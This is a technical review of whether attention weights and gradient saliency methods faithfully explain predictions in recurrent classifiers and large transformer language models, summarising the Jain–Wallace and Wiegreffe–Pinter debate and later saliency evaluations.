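# Limits of gradient and attention explanations for large language models

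## Attention weights, gradients and what an explanation must do

A large language model is a neural network that takes the text so far and computes a probability for every candidate next piece. A program then picks one, appends it and runs the network again. People who rely on the output often want to know why the model produced it. A common way to explain it is to score each input word by how much it contributed to the output, then colour the words by their scores. The set of scores is called an attribution.

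Attention weights and gradients have long served as such scores, partly because they are easy to obtain. An attention weight is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much information flows from one position in the text to another. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly. The best-known doubts about attention, including a 2019 dispute over whether attention weights explain anything at all, grew out of studies of small text classifiers with a single layer of attention. Much of the early criticism of gradient scores came from studies of image classifiers. Current language models have dozens of layers and write long answers instead of returning one label, so new evidence is needed to determine which doubts apply to them.

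### From tokens to a prediction

The network does not operate on words directly. Its units are tokens, which can be whole words or smaller word pieces, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains. Llama 3, the model family that Meta described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, and one token covers 3.94 characters of English on average. Training teaches the network to predict each token from the ones before it. The probability of a whole text is then a product of such predictions. For a text of three tokens it is:

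$$P(t_1,t_2,t_3) = P(t_1)\times P(t_2\mid t_1)\times P(t_3\mid t_1,t_2)$$

To make one prediction, the network first looks up a vector for each token, its embedding. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 that vector has 4,096 entries. A stack of layers then updates the vector at every position. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the two updates that layer $l$ makes at position $i$ roughly as follows, with normalisation steps left out:

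$$x_i^{\text{mid},l} = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_{h=1}^{H}\text{Attn}^{l,h}_i, \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid},l} + \text{FFN}^{l}(x_i^{\text{mid},l})$$

The sum runs over the layer's $H$ attention heads, parallel units that copy information from one position to another. The feed-forward network (FFN) transforms each position separately. The heads and the FFN change the vector only by adding to it, so *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a residual stream. At any depth, the stream is the original embedding plus the output of every layer so far. After the last layer, another matrix turns the stream at the final position into a logit, an unnormalised score, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

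Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so a token's logit is the sum of one term per attention head, one per feed-forward block and one for the embedding. This decomposition is useful for studying components, but it does not attribute the logit to input words, because each head's term already depends on what earlier layers added to the stream.

In this design, information moves between positions only through attention. Anything the third word of a prompt contributes to the next token must pass through at least one attention head, which is a large part of why attention weights look like a natural explanation.

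### Where a head reads and what it copies

For each position $i$, a head multiplies the residual stream by learned matrices to get a query $q_i$, and for each position $j$ up to and including $i$ it computes a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The attention score compares query and key. The softmax turns the scores into attention weights, and the head's output is the weighted sum of the values, multiplied by an output matrix $W_O$:

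$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m\le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad \text{Attn}_i = \sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\, v_j W_O$$

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced this mechanism for translation and wrote it for all positions at once as $\text{softmax}(QK^{T}/\sqrt{d_k})\,V$, where $d_k$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps high-dimensional vectors from producing very large scores, which would push the softmax into regions where its gradient is close to zero. When the model generates text, a mask sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity, so no position can draw on the tokens after it.

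For example, if three tokens get scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Adding 10 to all three scores would not change the weights, because they depend only on the differences between the scores. The weights always sum to 1, even when none of the tokens contains anything the head can use.

Elhage and colleagues rearranged the formula to separate two functions. The query and key matrices together determine where a head reads. The value and output matrices together determine what it copies from there and how that enters the residual stream. An attention weight reflects only the first function. If the vector $v_j W_O$ in the example has length 0.1 for the first token and length 5 for the second, the first token, with 0.665 of the attention, adds a vector of length 0.07. The second adds one of length 1.2, about eighteen times as long, even though a heat map of the weights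 would rank the first token higher.

Elhage and colleagues also proposed a thought experiment: run the model once, record all attention weights, and run it again with those weights frozen. In the small attention-only models they studied, the logits then become a linear function of the tokens, which is easy to interpret. But freezing the weights leaves out how the model computed them. From the second layer on, earlier heads affect the queries and keys of later ones, so changing a word in the prompt can change both where a later head attends and what information it reads there. In these later layers, the vector at position $j$ also contains information from other positions, so a high weight on position $j$ in layer 20 applies to that mixture and may have little to do with the token at $j$.

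Vaswani and colleagues hoped that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models", and they showed heads whose patterns seemed to follow the structure of sentences. The same year, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) warned in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that attention gave an incomplete picture of the recurrent networks of the time, because a word could also influence the output through the network's memory cell and recurrent state.

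### Gradients and deletion

Gradient methods skip the internal wiring and treat the network as one function. Let $f_w(x)$ be the logit or the probability of output token $w$, and let $x_i$ be the embedding of input token $i$. The plain gradient method, often called saliency, scores a token by the size of the gradient at its embedding:

$$A_i = \lVert \nabla_{x_i} f_w(x) \rVert$$

This measures sensitivity and never falls below zero. Gradient times input takes the dot product with the embedding instead:

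$$A_i = \nabla_{x_i} f_w(x)\cdot x_i$$

That score can be positive or negative. In a linear model, where the output is a sum of coefficients times inputs, it equals the term that each input adds to the sum. In a deep network it is a straight-line estimate taken at a single point, and it can miss an input's effect entirely. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat, which researchers call saturation. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so both methods give the input no credit, although the output is 1 only because of the input.

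Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input:

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The integral is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the input a score of 1, the whole change in the output. The scores always add up to the output for the input minus the output for the baseline, a property called completeness. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough for most networks and used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system.

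The baseline stands for an absence of information, and text has no obvious equivalent. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a vector of zeros for every token because training tends to leave unimportant words with short vectors, though they admit that it corresponds to no valid text. The Bau Lab's undated course notes, *Week 7*, list padding tokens, average embeddings and unrelated text as alternatives, and warn that the choice can change the scores dramatically. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) notes that a straight path also fits badly with word embeddings, which are isolated points in a large space. Most of the gradients in the sum therefore come from inputs that no text could produce.

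Leave-one-out needs no gradients. It removes a token, runs the model again and records the change:

$$A_i = f_w(x) - f_w(x_{-i})$$

Deleting each token in turn from a prompt of $n$ tokens takes $n+1$ runs, including one on the full prompt. The resulting scores directly measure the model's behaviour, which the other scores can't be assumed to do without further argument, but they only cover single deletions. If a prompt states the same date twice, deleting either mention may change nothing, in which case both score zero even though the answer depends on the date. Zhao and colleagues argue more generally that the method assumes independent inputs. They add that deletion produces text unlike anything in the training data, a problem that also affects the deletion metrics researchers use to grade other explanations.

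Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a function that shows how far these definitions can diverge, $\min(x_1,x_2)$, the smaller of two numbers. With $x_1=1$ and $x_2=3$, the output is 1. The plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline all give $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0. Setting either number to zero drops the output to zero, so a leave-one-out test gives each of them 1, a total of 2 for an output of 1. Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages an input's effect over all orders in which inputs could be added, give each ½. The scores differ because the methods define "contribution" differently, not because anyone made a mistake.

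Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every attribution method depends on assumptions, and that a heat map means little until its author states the reference point, path or type of deletion behind it. They cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

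The scores also depend on which output is being explained. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model may give "are" a high probability both because a verb is due and because the subject is plural, and a single set of scores mixes the two reasons. Ferrando and colleagues describe a contrastive version that replaces $f_w$ with $f_w - f_o$, the difference between the outputs for the chosen token and an alternative. If the alternative is "is", the effect of needing a verb largely cancels, and the remaining scores mostly reflect the subject's number.

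### Faithful and plausible explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue against choosing between conflicting methods by how sensible their heat maps look. They call an explanation plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it reflects the model's actual reasoning. In their worst case, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes that explanation for the model's reasoning.

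Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement cannot test faithfulness, because anyone who could see whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. When a heat map of a negative film review highlights the word "terrible", readers learn only that the map matches what they would have looked at themselves. Better decisions by users do not show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it, since highlighted content words would signal a correct answer, yet none of the highlights would accurately describe the model.

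Heat maps also assume that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg state this assumption without endorsing it. The $\min$ function violates independence, as does any sentence containing "not". They expect every method to fail in some cases, because an explanation simplifies and so loses information. They conclude that a single counterexample shows little, and that it is more useful to measure how well a method works for particular models, tasks and inputs. This standard is reasonable, and it makes evidence about how often and how badly a method fails more useful than a proof that it can fail.

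The faithfulness standard has proved hard to apply. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly and each test is a proxy with its own assumptions. Sun adds a third quality, utility, meaning whether an explanation helps people do what they set out to do. A good score on a faithfulness test may not be enough. In Sun's experiments where the model received context along with a question, token highlights that scored high on faithfulness were not necessarily good indicators of whether the model had used the context.

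### Which input mattered, and how the answer arose

*Week 7* assigns these two questions to different tools. Attribution is for the first. For the second, researchers look for circuits, which are groups of heads and feed-forward units that carry out a task together. The two questions are very different. For example, given the prompt "17 + 25 =", any decent attribution will mark the two numbers whether the network has memorised the sum or adds the digits and carries the one.

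Some methods ignore a network's internal workings by design. Sundararajan and colleagues require implementation invariance, which means that two networks that give the same output for every input must receive the same attributions, however differently they work inside. Gradients and integrated gradients meet this requirement, so they cannot distinguish two such networks. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that they had not addressed interactions between inputs or "the logic employed by the network". Jacovi and Goldberg found a related assumption behind much of the literature on faithfulness, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Accepting this assumption merges the two questions, so anyone who wants to know whether a model looked up a sum or worked it out has to reject it.

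Attention weights are part of the model's computation, so they are evidence of how an answer arose, but only of how information was routed inside each head. To measure the importance of an input word, a researcher has to combine the weights across heads and layers, and the architecture does not determine how to do so.

### From one vector to half a billion weights

This problem hardly comes up in a one-layer classifier, which produces one attention vector per text. A text of 1,000 tokens gets 1,000 weights, and a person can look at all of them. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so it produces 1,024 attention matrices. Because of the mask, position $i$ distributes its attention over $i$ positions, so a prompt of $n$ tokens has $n(n+1)/2$ weights per head. For 1,000 tokens, or about 3,900 characters of English, that is 500,500 weights per head and about 512 million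 in all. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the same 32-by-32 layout for LLaMA-7B and Mistral-7B, and a smaller stack for Gemma-7B.

| Model | Layers × heads | Attention matrices | Weights for a 1,000-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer classifier | one vector | none | 1,000 |
| Gemma-7B | 28 × 16 | 448 | 224 million |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 512 million |
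| Llama 3 70B | 80 × 64 | 5,120 | 2.6 billion |
| Llama 3 405B | 126 × 128 | 16,128 | 8.1 billion |

Looking only at the final position, which produces the next token, still leaves 1,024,000 weights in the 8B model. It also ignores how the model computed the vectors at the other positions. So anyone making an attention heat map for a large model must pick a layer, average the heads or multiply weights through the layers, and a test of the heat map is partly a test of that choice. Gradient methods avoid this problem because they return one score per input token, however deep the model is. If depth harms them, it does so by degrading the gradient.

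The count assumes that every layer uses full attention, which is no longer standard among the strongest open models. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) compares eleven of them as of September 2026. In MiMo-V2.6-Pro, 60 of the 70 layers use sliding-window attention, where a position can draw only on recent tokens. GLM-5.3-Flash combines 34 recurrent layers with 11 layers of sparse attention. Such models have fewer attention weights to inspect. The recurrent layers have no attention matrix and pass information between positions through a running state, so the 2017 objection about recurrent networks applies to them again.

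Generation also multiplies the work, because a classifier makes one prediction per text, while an answer of 500 tokens consists of 500 predictions, each of which can have its own attribution. Each token the model writes becomes input to the later predictions, so after a prompt of 1,000 tokens, a complete set of attributions for the answer has 624,750 scores. Integrated gradients at 20 to 300 steps would need between 10,000 and 150,000 gradient computations to produce them. Leave-one-out needs only about 1,500 runs, since a single run over the prompt and answer with one token missing shows the effect on every later token. However, those runs hold the rest of the answer fixed, and a model given the shorter prompt might have written something else from the first sentence on.

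We do not yet know how many of the old criticisms still hold when a score comes from a thousand attention heads instead of one. Depth and text generation may also cause failures that could not occur in a one-layer classifier. Any proposed replacement for these scores has to work better than they do on large language models.

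## Experiments on small recurrent text classifiers

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) set two conditions for treating attention weights as an explanation. The weights should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and a very different set of weights should produce a different prediction. Across twelve tasks, the recurrent models they trained did not consistently meet either condition.

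### Agreement with gradients and leave-one-out

Their main model has an encoder, one attention layer and an output layer. The encoder is a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text once in each direction and produces a vector $h_t$ for every word. The attention layer computes one weight $\alpha_t$ per word and adds up the vectors in those proportions. The output layer, with learned parameters $\theta$, turns the sum into a prediction:

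$$h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t, \qquad \hat y = \sigma(\theta\cdot h_\alpha)$$

Seven of the tasks were two-way classifications of a single text. Two of these covered sentiment, in single sentences (SST) and in whole film reviews (IMDb). The others covered tweets about adverse drug reactions, hockey versus baseball posts (20 Newsgroups), business versus world news, and hospital discharge summaries, with one task for diabetes and one for the type of anemia. The other five tasks involved two texts. Four were question answering, one on CNN articles and three on sets of simple artificial stories called bAbI. In the fifth, SNLI, the model classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

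Jain and Wallace compared the rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which measures how often two rankings put a pair of words in the same order. It is 1 if they always agree, 0 if they agree half the time and −1 if they never agree. A $\tau$ of 0.4 means that about 70% of pairs are in the same order. Their gradient score equals the absolute value of gradient times input, computed with the attention weights held fixed.

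| Task | BiLSTM, gradient | Averaging encoder, gradient | BiLSTM, leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| IMDb | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| CNN questions | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| bAbI, two supporting facts | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| SNLI | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 |

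The numbers are mean correlations with attention, and a range covers the different classes. For the BiLSTM, the gradient correlations run from 0.08 to 0.47 across all twelve tasks. The correlations on the long hospital documents are weak, but nearly all are statistically significant because a text of 2,000 words has so many pairs.

Gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention, by 0.2 or more on average, except on SNLI. Noise does not easily explain this gap, because it should affect every comparison. It does lower $\tau$, since most words in a document matter very little and their order is close to random. Jain and Wallace accepted this as a shortcoming, and also that attention might agree with the other measures on the few most important words.

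A more basic objection is that nobody knows the true importance of the words. According to Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, Neely and colleagues argued in 2021 that agreement between methods is not a proper test because it treats one of them as nearly ideal. Jain and Wallace did not claim that gradients gave the true importance. A low correlation shows that an attention heat map can't stand in for a gradient map, but it doesn't show which of the two is closer to what the model does.

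### Mixing before the attention layer

The third column of the table comes from a much simpler model, whose encoder computes each word's vector without using the neighbouring words. The gradient correlations rise to between 0.48 and 0.84. Jain and Wallace suspected that the BiLSTM caused the weaker correlations, because each $h_t$ can carry information from the whole text, yet a heat map shows the weight of $h_t$ on word $t$.

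The algebra supports them. Let $e_t$ be the embedding of word $t$. With attention held fixed, the gradient score of that word is, up to a factor shared by all words,

$$g_t \propto \left|\sum_s \alpha_s\,\theta\cdot\frac{\partial h_s}{\partial e_t}\,e_t\right|$$

In a BiLSTM, the sum runs over every position $s$ whose vector the word has influenced. A word with almost no attention of its own can score highly because it changed the vector at a position with a large weight. "Not" before "good" could work this way. In the averaging model, word $t$ influences only its own vector, and one term is left:

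$$g_t \propto \alpha_t\left|\theta\cdot\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial e_t}\,e_t\right|$$

In the averaging models, the attention weight is a factor in the gradient score, so much of the agreement between the two follows from how the score is calculated. The contrast is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that attention is a good explanation in simple models. The averaging models were also much worse at question answering, so the 0.84 on bAbI comes from a model that did the task poorly. Still, the contrast does show that the problem lies in the encoder, and a separate experiment with a different method supports the same conclusion.

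Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested the weaker claim that attention weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance to the output, whatever those vectors contain. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1 and ran the output layer again. Their models sorted texts into five or ten classes, for example by star rating or topic. Some models attended over all the words, others over sentence vectors in a final layer.

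Removing the item with the highest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one, but the effect was often tiny, even when the two weights differed by 0.4. In the recurrent models that attended over sentences, neither removal changed the predicted class in 84.2% to 89.6% of test texts, depending on the dataset. This is surprising because those models typically had ten or fewer sentences to attend to. Redundancy is probably part of the reason, since several sentences of a question may point to the same topic.

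*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) overstates Serrano and Smith's result by saying that removing low-attention tokens sometimes caused "catastrophic failures". Serrano and Smith found that the random item mattered more than the top one in only a small fraction of cases, and in those cases the difference was nearly always close to zero.

Next they removed items in ranked order, from the top, until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared ranking by attention weight with a random order, with ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight, and with ranking by the product of gradient and weight. Attention often beat the random order. But in every model with an encoder, the number of texts on which the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention was at least 1.6 times the number on which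 attention needed fewer. The gradient's advantage came from removing sets of items. When only the top item was removed, attention changed the class more often than the gradient did in 14 of 24 models.

The encoder made a large difference. With a recurrent encoder, the predicted class often changed only after most of the words had been removed, whichever ranking was used. With a convolutional encoder, where each vector draws only on close neighbours, the class changed much earlier. With no encoder, the share of words that had to be removed fell sharply, and attention rankings did as well as gradient rankings or better. Because this test actually removes words, the algebra above does not guarantee its outcome, so it is the better evidence that attention weights lose their meaning as word scores when the encoder spreads information between words.

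### Different weights, same prediction

To test their second condition, Jain and Wallace kept every $h_t$ fixed and changed only the attention weights. They first shuffled the weights at random, 100 times per text. In many texts, the typical change in the output was small even when one word had received most of the attention before shuffling.

They then searched for the most different weights that left the prediction alone. Leaving aside that they looked for several alternatives at once, the problem is to find weights $\tilde\alpha$ that

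$$\text{maximise } \text{JSD}(\tilde\alpha,\alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{TVD}\big(\hat y(\tilde\alpha),\hat y(\alpha)\big)\le\epsilon$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two sets of weights are. Its maximum is about 0.69, when the two sets put all their weight on different words. The total variation distance (TVD) measures the change in the output probabilities, and its limit $\epsilon$ was 0.01 for text classification and 0.05 for question answering. The search often found weights with a JSD close to the maximum. In one negative film review, the original weights favoured "waste" and the alternative favoured "was", while the predicted probability of a positive review stayed at 0.01. Jain and Wallace argued that the two words can't both be responsible for the prediction, so highlighting "waste" as the reason is misleading.

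Diabetes was an exception. When the model had predicted the disease, changing the attention weights did change the output. Jain and Wallace attribute this to a few words that almost always indicate diabetes, without which the prediction fails.

Some of the examples are weak evidence that attention fails to explain a model's answer. One bAbI story reads "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden", and the question is where Sandra is. The original attention weights favour the second "garden" and the alternative weights favour the first. The answer stays the same, but both sets of weights favour the word "garden", which is the answer.

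### The reply from Wiegreffe and Pinter

A few months later, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but criticized the search for alternative weights. The component that computes the weights is trained together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace disconnected it and set the weights directly, separately for each text, without showing that any model would produce such weights. The search's success is also unsurprising, because an average IMDb review has 179 tokens, which leaves 179 weights to adjust and a single number to keep constant.

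Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that attention is meant to provide *an* explanation, and that the existence of a second explanation does not make the first false. This objection is fair if an explanation only has to be plausible. They conceded that it is less convincing if the weights are supposed to identify what was responsible for the output.

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests, all on single-text, two-way classification with the same kind of BiLSTM. The first replaced the learned attention weights with equal ones and retrained the model. The loss was largest on Diabetes, where the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.775 to 0.706. It fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on the business and world news task and from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups. They dropped these last two datasets, since "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The small losses on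 these datasets undercut some of the most striking results in the original paper, including the correlation of 0.08 on 20 Newsgroups.

They then trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values, to see how much the attention weights vary from that alone. The weights hardly varied on SST but varied a lot for patients without diabetes, so finding very different weights for those patients means little.

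The third test imposed the attention weights from the trained BiLSTM on a simple network (an MLP) that processes each word separately. If the weights were arbitrary, they should not help another model.

| Weights imposed on the MLP | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the MLP itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
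| From the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From a BiLSTM trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the MLP performed better with the BiLSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, so the BiLSTM's weights contain information about which words matter for the task. This does not necessarily show which words drove the BiLSTM's own prediction. The BiLSTM computed the weights after reading the whole text, so they may pass on some of what it learned from context, which the MLP cannot otherwise access.

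The last row of the table belongs to the fourth test, which met their own objection. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model to give the same predictions as the first while attending differently. For each text, its training loss was

$$\text{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b) - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

where $a$ is the new model, $b$ the original, KL another measure of distance between two sets of weights, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training rewards different attention. Such models exist. On IMDb, one reached an average distance of 0.615, not far from the maximum, with an F1 score of 0.905 against the original's 0.902. On Diabetes, a distance of 0.646 lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.690. For a given distance, these models generally changed the predictions more than the text-by-text search did, and Wiegreffe and Pinter called the earlier result "a considerable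 exaggeration". Their own curves nevertheless lend some support to the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, as they acknowledged.

How damaging this is depends on whether two models with the same predictions must reason in the same way, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg identified. If they must, at least one of the two heat maps is wrong. Otherwise, the original model may rely on "waste" and the new one on something else, and each map could be right about its own model. The poor results in the last row of the table fit this second reading, since the alternative weights were mostly much less useful to the MLP. The new models may therefore be unusual, with attention that ordinary training would not produce.

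Neither side showed that attention is faithful. Jain and Wallace's correlation results still held after the exchange, as did a weaker form of their claim about alternative weights.

### The case for saliency, and its own failures

In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) argued that the dispute was about the wrong tool. Most of the papers were about which input words mattered most to a prediction, and the implied user was a developer who needs a faithful answer. Saliency methods, such as gradients and leave-one-out, are designed for that purpose. They mostly take into account the whole computation from the word embeddings to the output, while an attention weight describes one point along the way, where each vector may already mix information from several words. Bastings and Filippova also noted that training can make attention weights misleading about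 which words a model relies on.

They argued that convenience is a poor reason to use attention, since computing a gradient takes one line of code and one extra backward pass. They found it ironic that researchers judged attention by comparing it with gradients, since this raises the question of why not use the gradients instead. Even in translation, where attention maps first became popular, saliency matched words to their translations better than attention did, according to work they cited by Ding and colleagues. They did not object to studying what attention does inside a model, or to using it for other purposes, such as helping people finish a task faster.

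This is a good argument against attention heat maps but a weaker one for saliency maps, because a method designed for the right question can still give poor results. Bastings and Filippova endorsed no particular method and warned that a list of word scores is an explanation "only in a very narrow sense".

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) had already found evidence of problems with saliency methods in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, which examined the words these methods rank lowest. They removed the lowest-ranked word from an input, recomputed the scores and repeated this for as long as the prediction stayed the same. The remaining words should be the important ones. To find the shortest possible set of remaining words, they also searched over several low-ranked words at each step.

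When the procedure cut the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to the single word "did", the model still gave the correct answer from a passage on Nikola Tesla, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. On average, the procedure cut questions about text passages to 2.27 words and the second sentence in SNLI to 1.50 words. People could not do the tasks with the words that were left. Their score on the passage questions fell from 80.58 to 31.72, and they split almost evenly when choosing between the reduced version and one with random words removed.

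Another question asked where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, and its passage gave practice sites for two teams. The gradient ranked "Broncos" as the least important word, so it was removed first. The question cannot be answered without it, yet the model's confidence barely changed. Feng and colleagues attributed this to the model, which had not learned to lower its confidence on incomplete questions. On this view, the low score for "Broncos" was accurate and revealed a real fault in the model.

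That defence does not cover every result. In a question about who won a free advertisement, "advertisement" was the most important word at one step and the least important at the next, although the only change was the removal of the lowest-ranked word. Readers can learn little about the model's behaviour on similar questions from a heat map that changes so much after a trivial edit.

The faults also appeared in a second model with a different design, which made the same prediction 81.3% of the time when Feng and colleagues gave it reduced SNLI inputs. Fine-tuning the models to make less confident predictions on reduced inputs helped somewhat. The Tesla question then shrank only to "spend Astor money on?", and people's score on reduced questions about passages rose from 31.72 to 51.61, still far below their score on full questions.

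The models above all chose answers or labels, whereas Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, tested saliency on three models that predict the next word. Two were recurrent, an LSTM and a faster variant called a QRNN, and the third was a transformer with 16 layers. Ding and Koehn compared gradient times input with integrated gradients and with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over copies of the input with random noise added (here, 30 copies).

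Their plausibility test used subject-verb agreement. After "U.S. companies wanting to expand in Europe", the verb "are" is plural because of "companies", so a plural noun should get the highest score among the nouns. If a model wrongly predicts a singular verb, a singular noun should score highest. Ding and Koehn replaced each model's last layer with one that predicts only singular or plural, so that the scores wouldn't reflect other reasons for choosing a verb. To test faithfulness, they checked whether the scores stayed the same when nouns were swapped for others of the same number, and they compared a model's scores with those of a smaller model trained to imitate it.

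| Model and method | Right kind of noun on top | Consistency after noun swaps | Consistency with smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, gradient times input | 0.452 | 0.532 | 0.325 |
| LSTM, SmoothGrad | 0.780 | 0.481 | 0.242 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 0.816 | 0.736 | 0.548 |
| QRNN, gradient times input | 0.463 | 0.226 | 0.208 |
| QRNN, SmoothGrad | 0.575 | 0.166 | 0.043 |
| QRNN, integrated gradients | 0.697 | 0.448 | 0.259 |
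| Transformer, gradient times input | 0.551 | 0.367 | 0.160 |
| Transformer, SmoothGrad | 0.842 | 0.604 | 0.584 |
| Transformer, integrated gradients | 0.734 | 0.521 | 0.239 |

The first column is the fraction of newspaper sentences that passed, where picking the nearest noun would score about 0.5. The other columns are correlations, for cases where the model got the number right. Gradient times input did little better than chance in the transformer and worse than chance in the recurrent models. SmoothGrad was the best method for the transformer and the worst for the QRNN in both faithfulness tests. Ding and Koehn also built transformers of other depths and widths and found no clear pattern in how the scores changed. They advised testing a method on the exact model it is meant to explain.

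The last column needs caution because a 4-layer model that imitates a 16-layer one may reach the same predictions in a different way, in which case its scores should differ. The noun swaps are a cleaner test, but even the best method for the transformer reached only 0.604 on them. In one of the sentences, a smaller transformer correctly predicted a singular verb, but all three methods gave the top score to a singular noun that was not the subject. We can't tell from the scores whether the methods were wrong or the model got the right answer from the wrong word.

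### Which findings carry over to transformers

The search for alternative weights depends on the model having a single attention layer. Jain and Wallace could change the weights and leave everything else alone because only an output layer came afterwards. If someone changes the weights in layer 5 of a 32-layer transformer, the later layers receive different vectors and compute different weights of their own. The ease of finding alternatives in a BiLSTM is therefore weak evidence about transformers. So are the results of Wiegreffe and Pinter's MLP test, which needs one list of weights per text, and the good results with simple encoders, whose only counterpart in a transformer is the first layer.

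How much a model's predictions depend on attention varies with the task. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) shuffled the attention weights of trained models, which lowered accuracy by 5.1 points on IMDb but 41.0 on SNLI. In English-to-German translation, the quality score fell from 31.3 to 1.6. They argue that attention over a single text acts as a gate that turns each word up or down, whereas attention across two texts has to find what in one is relevant to the other. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) cites a 2022 survey in which Bibal and colleagues likewise conclude that the value of attention as an explanation depends heavily on the task.

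Some of that contrast comes from the design of the models. In the main SNLI model of Vashishth and colleagues, the second sentence affects the output only through the attention weights. With equal weights, the model can't use that sentence, and its accuracy falls to 33.9%, about the same as guessing among three labels. Attention was necessary in this model, but a necessary component doesn't always produce good word scores. Attention also mattered a great deal for question answering, where Jain and Wallace found some of their lowest correlations.

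Transformers resemble the two-text models in this respect, because information moves between positions only through attention. Vashishth and colleagues found that shuffling weights across the layers of BERT, an early transformer, substantially hurt performance even in single-text classification. Smaller changes to attention can still have no effect. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, raised the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in every layer and head of four small language models. At short range, the attention on those words grew by 16% to 24%. Predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model showed early signs of harm, and the effects in a fourth model roughly cancelled out. Dangal and Shakya had not confirmed that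 attention also shifted at the longer distances where they measured no effect, so this is modest evidence that more attention on a word does not necessarily give it more influence.

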